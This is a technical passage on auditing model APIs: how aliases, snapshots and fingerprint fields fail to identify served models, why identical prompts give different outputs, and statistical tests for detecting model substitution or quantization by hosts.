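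In 2025, Anthropic typically moved an alias to a new snapshot within a week of the snapshot's release, and it advised customers to use dated names in finished products. It dropped the dates from model names starting with the Claude 4.6 generation. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* warns that many people therefore mistake a name like `claude-sonnet-4-6` for an alias, when it refers to one fixed snapshot. The older `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias. Developers can check a name with the request described in Anthropic's *Get a Model*, which returns the full model ID behind an alias. If they store the reply every day, they can build their own dated history of which snapshot an alias pointed to.

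In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum titled *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a user asks when `gpt-4o` began pointing to its August 2024 snapshot. The reply is a hand-typed table of aliases and snapshots with no dates, so it doesn't answer the question.

A fixed snapshot doesn't hold constant everything that affects a model's output. Anthropic promises not to update the "weights or configuration" of an existing model ID, but says the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around the model can change. It names an infrastructure update as the most likely cause of unexpected differences under a stable ID. The promise rules out a retrained model under the old ID, but not a stricter safety classifier. The filter example above shows how much of such a change a user could notice.

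Hosts also retire snapshots, but not always at the same time. Abraham and Bucknall note that Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on April 20, 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until September 10. The developer Cohere retired one of its models 338 days before Bedrock's retirement date for it. A researcher repeating an old experiment may therefore find the weights at another host, though the rest of the configuration may differ.

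### OpenAI's fingerprint field

Some OpenAI API responses include a field called `system_fingerprint`, which is more specific than a snapshot name. OpenAI's documentation describes this short code as representing the backend configuration behind the model, and Microsoft tells developers on Azure to use it to monitor backend changes. If the code worked like the manifest hash $H$, an outsider could detect any change by comparing two strings.

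Ristea and Mavroudis tested this between March 11 and May 10, 2026. They collected 69,600 values of the field, 11,600 for each of six model names. They measured each name about twice a day on average, each time sending 100 requests with the same prompt, a temperature of 0 and a fixed seed, a number that makes random choices repeatable. They sent everything from one American account over one stable internet address so that nothing on their side could cause the field to vary.

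| Model name | Type | Distinct values | Share of the most common value |
|---|---|---|---|
| `gpt-4.1` | Alias | 223 | 7.2% |
| `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` | Snapshot | 163 | 8.4% |
| `gpt-4o` | Alias | 137 | 10.4% |
| `gpt-4o-2024-05-13` | Snapshot | 37 | 18.8% |
| `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` | Snapshot | 129 | 10.2% |
| `gpt-4o-2024-11-20` | Snapshot | 77 | 14.8% |

These figures make the field useless as a simple alarm. Suppose a developer stores the value from one request and later compares it with the value from another, both picked at random from the two months. If $p_k$ is the share of requests with value $k$, the chance that the two match is

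$$\sum_k p_k^2 \;\le\; p_{\max}\sum_k p_k \;=\; p_{\max}$$

where $p_{\max}$ is the share of the most common value. Even for the steadiest snapshot, the two values would match at most 18.8% of the time. The developer would get an alarm in at least 81% of comparisons, and for `gpt-4.1` in about 93%. A user had noticed the problem on a much smaller scale in a forum post, *AI model fingerprints are not unique*, after four trials of `gpt-3.5-turbo` returned two different values.

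The hundreds of values for GPT-4.1 don't show whether, or how often, OpenAI changed the model's weights. The value depends on the backend, which can include the serving software, the hardware and other settings as well as the weights, and OpenAI has never published exactly what determines the value. A large group of servers running slightly different software could produce this whole pattern with one unchanged set of weights. If OpenAI had replaced the weights in April, the new values would have been hard to pick out among the others.

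Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that dated names don't lead to a consistent serving configuration. This is convincing if every software build counts as a separate configuration. But they define a name as unstable only when it leads to *materially* different configurations, and they report the labels, not whether the answers differed. They do firmly establish that the field can't serve as a reference, because a later reader can't use it to recover the system that someone tested.

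An outsider who collected thousands of these values could get a good idea of which snapshot an alias points to. The `gpt-4o` alias and the August 2024 snapshot shared 121 values, which is 88% of the alias's values and about 94% of the snapshot's. That fits OpenAI's statement that the alias pointed to this snapshot at the time. The May and November 2024 snapshots shared no values with any other name. The match is less close for `gpt-4.1`, which returned 67 values that never appeared under its snapshot, and the paper doesn't explain them.

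OpenAI's documentation now marks the field as deprecated, and the newer Responses API doesn't return it.

### The Silent Updates Scorecard

Abraham and Bucknall studied how much providers disclose in general. Their Silent Updates Scorecard uses the public record to answer 29 questions about nine companies that develop models and sell access to them: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. The questions cover topics such as version names, changelogs, retirement rules and safety evaluations. They also assessed seven inference hosts on four separate questions.

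Developers scored an average of 16.4 out of 37 points, or 44.4%. OpenAI had the most points, with 23, and Meta the fewest, with 8. Cohere had 22 points but a slightly higher percentage than OpenAI, because two questions about chatbots didn't apply to Cohere.

| What the public can find | Developers |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| A changelog or release notes | 8 of 9 |
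| Numerical results of safety tests | 7 of 9 |
| Documentation of a name that customers can pin | 5 of 9 |
| A central list of the snapshot behind each alias | 2 of 9 |
| Changelog entries that flag safety-relevant changes | 2 of 9 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 of 9, in part |
| A way to tie an API answer to a safety evaluation | 0 of 9 |
| A content policy tied to a model version | 0 of 9 |
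| The snapshot currently behind the chatbot | 0 of 7 |

The paper gives two figures for how many of the nine developers document changes in the behaviour of existing versions: four in the text and three in the score printed next to it. Either figure is fewer than half, so it remains true that developers announce new models far more reliably than they describe changes to old ones.

One person did all the scoring, which matters for questions that call for judgment. A co-author checked whether the evidence, more than 270 entries, supported the scores but did not score the companies independently, so nobody knows how often two raters would have agreed. Whenever all the developers scored zero on a question, Abraham and Bucknall searched specifically for counterexamples, which makes those zeros more trustworthy than a difference of two or three points between companies. Meta's low total may partly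 reflect the waiting list for its API. The Scorecard measures what companies publish, so a low score isn't evidence that a company changes its models in secret.

The most important zero concerns what Abraham and Bucknall call the chain of custody, the link from a published safety evaluation to the system that customers use. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card contains detailed safety results for `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`, while API customers can call the dated snapshot `gpt-5-2025-08-07`. OpenAI doesn't state in the card which snapshot produced the results, and no public document connects them to the model an auditor can query.

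Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the company ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot, which customers can call by name. However, some of the card's results for dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. This is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, but those scores don't describe the released model. Customers also can't confirm that they are getting the tested snapshot, because the model name in an API response is only the provider's own statement.

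A separate review, *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, examined the documentation of seven developers and six hosts and found no complete chain either. It also sent fixed prompts to a deployed model for 30 days. The model's behaviour varied, but the review couldn't attribute the variation to a cause because nothing public linked the model to a tested version.

Abraham and Bucknall argue that the link is missing by choice, not because of technical limits. Their best evidence is Replicate, a host that identifies each deployed version by a hash of its content and keeps old versions available through its API. An evaluator can publish the hash with her results, and a reader can call the same version a year later. The overall host scores don't reflect this advantage. Replicate got three points out of four, the same as five other hosts, because the rubric gives equal credit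 for any identifier that doesn't change. Abraham and Bucknall also propose rules for when a provider should have to disclose a change or retest.

An evaluator can't compute the hash of what is in a server's memory, so she has to trust Replicate to load the version she asked for, unless the hardware itself supplies a signed statement. Abraham and Bucknall therefore slightly overstate what the hash does when they write that it lets her verify that the served version is identical to the one she tested. The hash is still useful because a host that serves different files under a content hash has broken an explicit promise, whereas a provider can point an alias at a new model as routine maintenance.

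A single hash of everything would be less useful for a provider the size of OpenAI, because its serving software and hardware vary so much that the hash would probably change as often as `system_fingerprint` did. The provider could instead publish a separate hash for each component, as in the customer-service manifest. The software hash might then change every day, while the hashes for the weights and filter settings would change only when the company altered them.

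## Why an unchanged model gives different answers

The same prompt can produce different answers even if every hash in a provider's record stays the same. Some of this variation is deliberate, because the serving software draws each token at random. The rest comes mostly from rounding errors, which remain even when a customer turns the randomness off. A test that ignores either source of variation will report model changes that never happened.

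### Deliberate randomness

The softmax formula turns each token's score $z$ into a probability that depends on the temperature $T$. Dividing the probability of token $i$ by that of token $j$ leaves

$$\frac{P(i,T)}{P(j,T)} = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{e^{z_j/T}} = e^{(z_i - z_j)/T}$$

The relative probability of two tokens depends only on the gap between their scores, and a lower temperature magnifies that gap. If "yes" is four times as likely as "no" at $T = 1$, it is about a million times as likely at $T = 0.1$. At $T = 0$ the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips it and always takes the token with the highest score, a method called greedy decoding.

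Random sampling is fairly easy to allow for, because the probabilities determine how much the answers should vary. A model with a steady 80% chance of saying "yes" will do so between 72 and 88 times in 100 requests about 97% of the time. Many testers set the temperature to zero to get the same answer every time, but the answers often still vary.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum. In BF16, a 16-bit format that many hosts use to run models, the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in this format. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds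 down to 1, and adding 0.0027 to that also rounds down to 1.

In the 32-bit format FP32, both orders give 1.0043. Other numbers can still give different sums in FP32, but the differences are much smaller. A language model adds thousands of products to compute each number in a matrix multiplication, so the order of addition can change the result at many steps.

The software that runs language models normally fixes the order in which the cores of a graphics processor (GPU) combine their results, so a server that received exactly the same set of requests would return the same answers. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He disputes the common explanation that the order changes because the cores work in parallel and finish unpredictably. He multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result each time.

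The same request can get slightly different scores at busy and quiet hours because the server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch varies with traffic. When the batch is large, each core can work out whole sums by itself. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum between several cores and adds their partial results at the end, which changes the order of addition and can slightly change the result. The customer can neither see nor control the size of the batch.

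Other customers' requests can also affect the output of a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. These subnetworks have limited capacity, so the other requests in a batch can influence which ones process a given token (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025, *DiFR*).

These effects also occur in commercial services. Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the letter "x" over two weeks in August 2025, and the logprobs of the possible next tokens fluctuated around their averages. A developer who collects reference answers only at night may therefore mistake the effects of daytime traffic for a change in the model. Collecting them during both busy and quiet hours can reduce this risk.

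### How one token changes the rest of an answer

A rounding error usually has no visible effect at temperature zero, because the most likely token is well ahead of the others. When two tokens are almost tied, the error can change which one is picked. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In a second run of the same prompt, "have" got 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so greedy decoding picked "have" instead. Each word depends on the words before it, so a single different word can change the rest of the answer.

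He measured how often this happens with Qwen3-235B, a large open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. He asked it to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Later near-ties split the answers further, and the most common version appeared only 78 times.

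Two of these answers picked at random would match at most 7.8% of the time, so an auditor who compared whole answers word for word would raise a false alarm in at least 92% of comparisons. Comparing only the first 100 tokens would have produced no false alarms. These results come from one prompt, and other prompts could reach a near-tie much sooner.

Horace He's remedy is to make the calculation batch-invariant, meaning the software adds up the numbers for each request in the same order however many other requests are in the batch. For matrix multiplication, it divides the work the same way for every batch size, even if this leaves some cores idle. For attention, the step in which a model weighs the earlier text, it cuts the text into pieces of a fixed size. For example, 1,000 tokens always become three pieces of 256 and one of 232, instead of a number of pieces that depends on how many cores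 are free. With these changes, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

The remedy makes the model slower. In He's tests, matrix multiplication ran about 20% slower than with the standard library. In a separate test with a smaller model on one GPU, 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 with his first version and 42 after he improved the attention step. He had not optimized the code much, so the remaining increase of roughly 60% could probably be reduced. Still, the slowdown gives hosts that compete on price a reason not to use the remedy.

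### Different hardware

Batch invariance guarantees identical answers only if the hardware and software stay the same. A host that owns several kinds of GPU may send one request to an older chip and the next to a newer one. The chips round differently, and the software adds numbers in different ways on each.

Yuan and colleagues ran four open models with greedy decoding in 12 set-ups, covering every combination of two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. They calculated how much each model's accuracy on the mathematics tests AIME'24 and MATH500 varied across the set-ups, measured as a standard deviation.

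| Model | AIME'24 in BF16 | MATH500 in BF16 | AIME'24 in FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 points | 1.04 points | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 points | 1.59 points | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 points | 0.83 points | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 points | 0.94 points | 0 |

The largest figure comes from AIME'24, which has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 points. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same model's accuracy varied by about one point. Reasoning models vary more because they write thousands of tokens before they answer, which gives them more chances to reach a near-tie. The length of the first model's answers on AIME'24 had a standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens.

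FP32 nearly removes the variation, but it uses more memory and slows the model. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, tried fixing the order of addition across different chips and batch sizes. In seven test multiplications, three generations of Nvidia GPU produced bit-identical results. With the earlier FP32 method from Yuan and colleagues, none of the seven matched on all three. The new method doesn't cover attention, so it can't yet guarantee identical answers from a whole model.

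### Different serving software

Hosts can also choose between many inference engines, the programs that load a model and generate its answers. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, counted 200 of them. They ran five open models on four tests of mathematics, science, factual knowledge and programming, using five popular engines (vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama) and Hugging Face's transformers library as a reference. To isolate the engine's effect, they used the same 16-bit precision, prompts and type of GPU, set the temperature to zero and processed one request at a time.

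The largest gap was 16.6 percentage points, on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B got 78.47% right with the reference program and 61.87% with Ollama, and its final answers differed between the two programs on 27.37% of the problems. The three Qwen3 models varied by less than 0.4 points on the same test. The large gaps persisted on another type of GPU and at a temperature of 0.7. The share of successful attempts to get the DeepSeek model to break its safety rules also varied by 8.9 points depending on the program.

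Pape and colleagues then looked for the causes by changing one thing at a time. These are some of their results for the DeepSeek model:

| Change to the engine | Engine | Test | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn off a default repetition penalty of 1.1 | Ollama | GSM8K | +11.67 points |
| Remove an extra start token from the prompt | Ollama | GSM8K | +7.35 points |
| Remove an extra start token from the prompt | LMDeploy | GSM8K | +4.70 points |
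| Stop reusing stored work from earlier prompts | Ollama | GPQA (science) | +3.54 points |
| Stop reusing stored work from earlier prompts | llama.cpp | GPQA | −0.51 points |
| Always break exact ties in the same way | LMDeploy | GPQA | −3.54 points |

The biggest losses came from two hidden defaults, the repetition penalty and the extra start token, which a host can correct once it knows about them. The other changes affect rounding or the choice between tied tokens and can move a score either way. GPQA has only 198 questions, so 3.54 points is a net change of seven answers.

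Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026) found a similar mix of causes in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect*, which compared five ways of running three small models. One of the five was a thin wrapper around the reference program and used the same copy of the model. With greedy decoding, its results did not differ significantly from the reference in any of 33 comparisons. When each program used its own default settings, 19 of the 33 differed significantly. Overall, the researchers attribute about 39% of the variation a user would see under default settings to the software itself, and the rest to random sampling and differing defaults.

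### Legitimate differences between hosts

Two honest hosts can serve the same weights with different settings, often without documenting them. A customer who doesn't specify a temperature gets the host's default. Many hosts also truncate the list of candidate tokens. With a "top-p" setting of 0.8, for example, the software keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least 80%. If four tokens have probabilities of 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%, it keeps the first two and rescales them to about 71% and 29%, so an auditor will never see the other two, even with repeated sampling.

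Penalties can also have a large effect. At $T = 1$, a presence penalty of 1.5 reduces the probability of a token that has already appeared, relative to one that hasn't, by a factor of about 4.5.

A default system prompt can change a model's answers even if nobody edits it. The standard prompt template for Meta's Llama 3.2, for example, inserts the current date. When Cooper and colleagues ran tests past midnight, up to 37.6% of prompts got different answers on different GPUs solely because the date had changed. They had to hold the date constant before they could measure the effect of the hardware. An auditor who sends the same question every day can mistake the same effect for drift.

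### Why a test needs a composite null

A test that compares a host with one reference set-up treats all these choices as evidence of substitution. The composite null replaces the single reference with a set $C$ of acceptable configurations. The null hypothesis is then that at least one of them explains the answers:

$$H_0:\ \text{for some } c \in C,\quad P_{\text{actual}}(y|x) = P_c(y|x)\ \text{ for every prompt } x$$

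The auditor has to keep false alarms below her limit $\alpha$ for every configuration in the set, including the one most likely to look suspicious:

$$\max_{c \in C} \Pr(\text{alarm} \mid c) \le \alpha$$

Leaving a configuration out of $C$ can cause false alarms. *API-TAIL* uses between 16 and 19 configurations, five of which include penalties. Without those five, its false-alarm rate for one model's own developer rose from 3.5% to 26.9% in one of four settings. The set also contains a default system prompt, but the test still flagged a host that openly adds a different one, in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with longer ones.

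Accepting more configurations makes real substitution harder to detect. Suppose an auditor asks 20 yes-or-no questions and accepts a host that answers yes 60% of the time instead of 50%. She can still catch a substitute that answers yes 80% of the time, and does so in 63% of audits. If the acceptable configurations range from 30% to 70%, she can flag a substitution only when she gets at least 18 yeses or at most two, and she catches the same substitute in only 21% of audits. With 200 questions, she could catch it more than 90% of the time. But if an acceptable configuration also answers yes 80% of the time, no number of repetitions will distinguish it from the substitute, and she needs a different question.

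Karvonen and colleagues saw this loss of sensitivity with a method that recomputes a provider's answers. When they accepted two types of GPU as legitimate, the greater variation made it harder to notice that a provider had raised the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.1.

Statistics can't determine whether $C$ should include quantized models. Quantization and a different order of addition both change the scores through rounding, and there is no natural point at which the change becomes dishonest. The loss of quality doesn't settle the question either. Masoudian and colleagues cite earlier work in which 8-bit and 4-bit models lost 2 to 8 percentage points of accuracy, while one model lost more than that at full 16-bit precision under Ollama's hidden defaults.

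The choice can decide the result of an audit. Karvonen and colleagues include precision in the specification a provider must follow, so an 8-bit copy of a 16-bit model fails. *API-TAIL* accepts some 8-bit and 4-bit versions, and its test flagged three Qwen endpoints with 4-bit weights in at most 0.3% of audits. That result suits a buyer who only wants the right model, but a buyer who paid for 16-bit weights would get almost no warning.

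If a host advertises a precision, the auditor can hold it to that precision. If it doesn't, the customer has to specify one in the contract or the auditor has to choose a rule. She should choose it before she looks at the answers, as *API-TAIL* did with its acceptable set, because otherwise she could pass or fail a host by changing the definition of the model.

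## Tests that compare returned text

Every API returns text, so a test that needs nothing else can work on any host, whatever the provider chooses to disclose.

### Repeated benchmarks

The simplest method is to give a model the same test at intervals and compare the scores, as Chen and colleagues did with the two GPT-4 snapshots. A large drop is easy to detect and to explain to a manager or regulator, but a small one is hard to distinguish from chance variation in the scores.

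Suppose a developer gives a programming model 50 tasks a day and it normally solves 60% of them. Its daily score will usually fall within 14 points of that figure, and pooling a week of results reduces the margin to about 5 points. In April 2026, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's prompt that lowered one test score by 3% and stayed in place for four days. This developer would almost certainly have missed the change.

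Asking more questions reduces the margin but costs more. MMLU, a multiple-choice test, has 14,042 questions. Chauvin and colleagues calculated that asking only its 100 abstract algebra questions once an hour would cost $332 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. That is affordable for monitoring one endpoint but not hundreds.

To measure how small a change this exam can detect, Chauvin and colleagues built TinyChange, a set of 290 altered copies of five small open models. They made the copies by briefly fine-tuning a model, deleting some of its weights or adding random noise to them. The algebra questions separated altered from unaltered models with an AUC of 0.878, which is surprisingly good for such a short exam. The researchers compared accuracy on each question, using ten answers per question, as well as the total score. This helped because changes on individual questions can cancel out in the total.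 For example, a model that starts failing question 12 and passing question 40 keeps the same total score.

Benchmarks are worse at detecting quantization. Cai and colleagues compared five models with copies that used 8-bit floating-point weights (FP8). On MMLU, no copy scored more than half a point below its original, and one scored slightly above it. On the science test GPQA, the 8-bit copy of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 33.2% and the original 29.6%. The only drop large enough that it might make a customer suspicious was on a mathematics test, where the smallest Llama model fell from 20.4% to 15.2%.

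If the host doesn't disclose its temperature, even a clear drop in scores could come from a higher temperature rather than a different model. Because benchmark questions are public, a dishonest host can recognize them, send them to the real model and answer all other prompts with a cheaper one. Cai and colleagues call this benchmark evasion, and it defeats any audit that relies on a known list of prompts.

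### Model Equality Testing

Benchmark scoring also discards most of the model's output. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, note that auditors usually run benchmarks with greedy decoding, which only checks whether the most likely tokens are still the same. Short exam answers also differ from the long texts that most customers want. They instead collect ordinary answers from the endpoint and from a reference, either a trusted copy or an earlier sample, and test whether both sets could come from the same distribution.

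The test starts with a measure of how alike two answers are. Gao and colleagues count the positions at which both have the same token:

$$k(y,y') = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}\{y_i = y'_i\}$$

Here $L$ is the maximum length, and the software pads shorter answers. This measure is a Hamming kernel, after the Hamming distance, which counts the positions where two strings differ. The kernel goes into the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between the reference distribution $P$ and the endpoint's distribution $Q$:

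$$\text{MMD}(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim P}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim Q}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P,\,y'\sim Q}[k(y,y')]$$

Each of the first two terms is the average agreement between two answers from the same source. The last term subtracts twice the average agreement between answers from different sources. If both sources serve the same model, the terms cancel apart from random variation.

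Suppose an auditor asks for two words to complete "Today the weather is" and collects four answers from each side:

| Source | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | very warm | very warm | very cold | quite warm |
| Endpoint | rather mild | rather mild | rather cold | quite mild |

The reference answers form six pairs. One pair matches on both words, four match on one and one matches on none, so the average number of matches is 6/6 = 1. The endpoint's answers also average 1. Of the 16 pairs with one answer from each side, one shares "cold" and another shares "quite", and the rest share nothing, for an average of 2/16 = 0.125. The estimated MMD is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.125 = 1.75.

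To find out whether 1.75 is large, the auditor can use a permutation test. If the two sources are the same, it shouldn't matter which answers she labels "reference" and which "endpoint". So she shuffles the labels, recalculates the MMD and notes how often the shuffled value is at least as high as the real one. Eight answers split into two groups of four in 35 ways, and only the real split gives an MMD as high as 1.75, so her p-value is 1/35, or about 0.029. In a real audit, she would use many prompts, compare only answers to the same prompt and try a random sample of shuffles, because there are too many to list.

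Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had altered themselves. They had the original and altered models continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia for up to 50 tokens at a temperature of 1, and collected an average of ten answers per prompt from each model. The test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized copies and copies with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words. It also detected fine-tuning, with power above 50% after one pass through 1,000 training examples, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

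These figures come from comparing tokens. Many APIs return only text, and different model families divide text into tokens differently, so an auditor often has to compare characters instead, which weakens the test. With Llama 3.1 8B as the reference, the character-based test detected a 4-bit copy or a model from another family essentially every time, and the older Llama 3 8B 76% of the time. It detected an 8-bit copy only 7% of the time, which is little better than guessing because its false-alarm rate was 5%.

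In the summer of 2024, the researchers applied the test to 31 endpoints at nine companies that served Meta's Llama 3 and 3.1 models, for less than a dollar per audit. They treated both 32-bit and 16-bit weights as acceptable and flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from those of both versions. Eleven endpoints failed at least one of the tests: all four at Perplexity, three at Amazon, two at Groq and one each at Fireworks and Replicate. The answers from Perplexity's Llama 3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did.

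These results are from 2024 and don't show what these companies serve now. A failure also doesn't mean that a company swapped the model. Perplexity's answers varied less than the reference answers, but a sampling setting could explain that as easily as different weights could, and the null hypothesis allowed for differences in precision but not in default prompts or penalties. Passing doesn't prove much about precision either, since Together AI passed every test although it disclosed that it quantized models. Percy Liang, who co-wrote the paper, is a cofounder of Together AI. The paper discloses this and says that no provider saw the results before publication.

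Model Equality Testing also has trouble detecting small edits. On TinyChange, Chauvin and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.670 for it, against 0.878 for the algebra exam, though running it hourly would cost less than half as much. The exam could reliably detect the loss of a sixteenth of a model's weights, while Model Equality Testing could do so only when half were lost. The exam's lower temperature of 0.1 probably helped by reducing random variation. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses both methods as baselines for a newer test.

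### Ranking one answer among many

Model Equality Testing normally sends each prompt about ten times, which ordinary customers rarely do. A host that noticed the repetition could send those requests to the real model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by sending each prompt to the host only once. It uses real questions that people had asked ChatGPT, so the audit looks like normal traffic. A trusted copy of the model on the auditor's own computer answers every prompt 100 times.

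The auditor then scores all 101 answers by how well her copy predicts each one. For each token, she finds its rank in the copy's list of candidates, ordered from most to least likely, and takes the natural logarithm of that rank. The average of these logarithms is the answer's score. An answer whose four tokens were the copy's first, first, third and tenth choices scores (0 + 0 + 1.10 + 2.30)/4 = 0.85. Zhu and colleagues tried five ways of scoring and chose this one because it best separated a model from its altered copies.

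Next she ranks the host's answer among the 100 local ones. If $b_i$ of the local answers to prompt $i$ have a lower score than the host's and $t_i$ have the same score, the rank is

$$r_i = \frac{b_i + U_i\,t_i}{100}$$

where $U_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. An answer that scores higher than 62 local answers and ties with three gets a rank between 0.62 and 0.65. If the host runs the same model with the same settings, its answer is just another draw from the same pile and is equally likely to land anywhere in it. Over many prompts, the ranks should therefore spread evenly between 0 and 1. A different model's answers tend to bunch up, often at the surprising end.

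The Cramér–von Mises test measures how uneven the ranks are. It sorts the $n$ ranks from lowest to highest and compares the $k$-th lowest, $r_{(k)}$, with $e_k = (k - 0.5)/n$, the value it would have if the spacing were perfectly even:

$$\omega^2 = \sum_{k=1}^{n}\big(r_{(k)} - e_k\big)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}$$

For four prompts, the evenly spaced values are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, and the limit for a 5% false-alarm rate is a little under 0.5. Ranks of 0.10, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.90 give $\omega^2 = 0.02$, so the auditor would not report a difference. Ranks of 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 give $\omega^2 = 0.61$, so the auditor would report a difference after only four prompts.

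Zhu and colleagues compared their test with MMD, allowing each method 100 requests to the host. They had a quantized copy answer a growing share of the requests, from none to all, and averaged each method's power over that range. A test that raised only false alarms would score about 0.05.

| Quantized copy | Rank test | MMD |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.59 | 0.50 |
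| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Neither test could reliably detect the 8-bit copies of Gemma and Mistral, nor could a third test the researchers tried. The rank test's advantage on 4-bit copies also depends on the questions. Its score for 4-bit Gemma fell from 0.39 on ordinary chat to 0.14 on programming tasks, where MMD did slightly better. The rank test was better at detecting other changes, such as fine-tuning and hidden system prompts.

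The researchers also audited four live endpoints. Both tests flagged Llama 3.2 3B at the hosts Nebius and Novita in more than 94% of trials, and neither usually flagged Gemma at Nebius. MMD flagged Mistral on Hugging Face's service in every trial, but the rank test flagged it in only 19%. MMD was reacting to a formatting difference. Hugging Face dropped the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character one place to the left of its position in the reference. Once the researchers restored the space, MMD flagged the endpoint in only 21% of trials. An auditor who relied on the first MMD result would have wrongly concluded that the host had changed the model.

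The rank test needs the model's weights, so nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic can use it on GPT or Claude. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested it against a host that knows exactly how it works. The test also compares the host with a single set-up, so a host that runs the right model at a different temperature will produce uneven ranks too.

### API-TAIL

*API-TAIL* tries to get around that last difficulty. Honest settings, such as a higher temperature or a penalty, change all of a host's answers somewhat, whereas partial substitution, such as sending one request in ten to another model, makes a few answers odd and leaves the rest unchanged. The test therefore removes any effect shared by the whole batch and counts the odd answers that remain.

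An audit normally uses 200 prompts, each sent once. The auditor feeds every returned answer through her own copy of the claimed model and measures how surprising each token is. The surprisal of the token at position $t$ is $s_t = -\log q_t(y_t)$, where $q_t(y_t)$ is the probability that the model gave it. Some positions are naturally harder to predict than others, so she subtracts the average surprisal $H_t$ that the model would expect at that position and divides by the expected spread. With $\sigma_t^2$ for the variance at each position, the score of an answer at temperature $T$ is

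$$z(T) = \frac{\sum_t \big(s_t(T) - H_t(T)\big)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2(T)}}$$

If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and "no" 0.2, the surprisal is 0.22 for "yes" and 1.61 for "no". The average surprisal is 0.50 and the standard deviation is 0.55. A single "no" scores (1.61 − 0.50)/0.55 = 2, which is mildly unusual. If an answer contains four such positions and the host returns "no" at all four, the total excess over the average is four times as large but the standard deviation only doubles, so the score is 4. An honest host would return that answer about once in 600 tries.

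The auditor doesn't know what temperature the host uses, so she fits one from the answers. She calculates all 200 scores at each temperature from 0.30 to 1.80, in steps of 0.01, and picks the temperature at which they come closest to adding up to zero:

$$\hat{T} = \arg\min_{T}\left|\sum_{r=1}^{N} z_r(T)\right|$$

If the host samples at temperature 1.0 and the tester scores the answers at 0.5, almost all of them will look too surprising. Scoring at a higher temperature raises the expected surprisal and brings the total difference between observed and expected surprisal back to zero. Fitting the temperature this way also corrects for part of the effect of penalties and default prompts, although those aren't changes of temperature. A few substituted answers change the fitted temperature only slightly. In one setting, replacing 10% of the answers raised it from 0.50 to 0.57.

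She then counts the answers that still score above 3:

$$K = \#\{r : z_r(\hat{T}) > 3\}$$

Honest hosts also produce a few of these, and some honest configurations produce more than others. To set a threshold, the auditor runs the claimed model herself under each configuration she accepts as legitimate. She simulates 2,000 honest audits per configuration and finds the count that 95% of them don't exceed. The threshold $\tau$ is the highest of these counts, and she flags the host if $K > \tau$. For 200 requests, the thresholds were between 5 and 8, depending on the model and the length of the answers.

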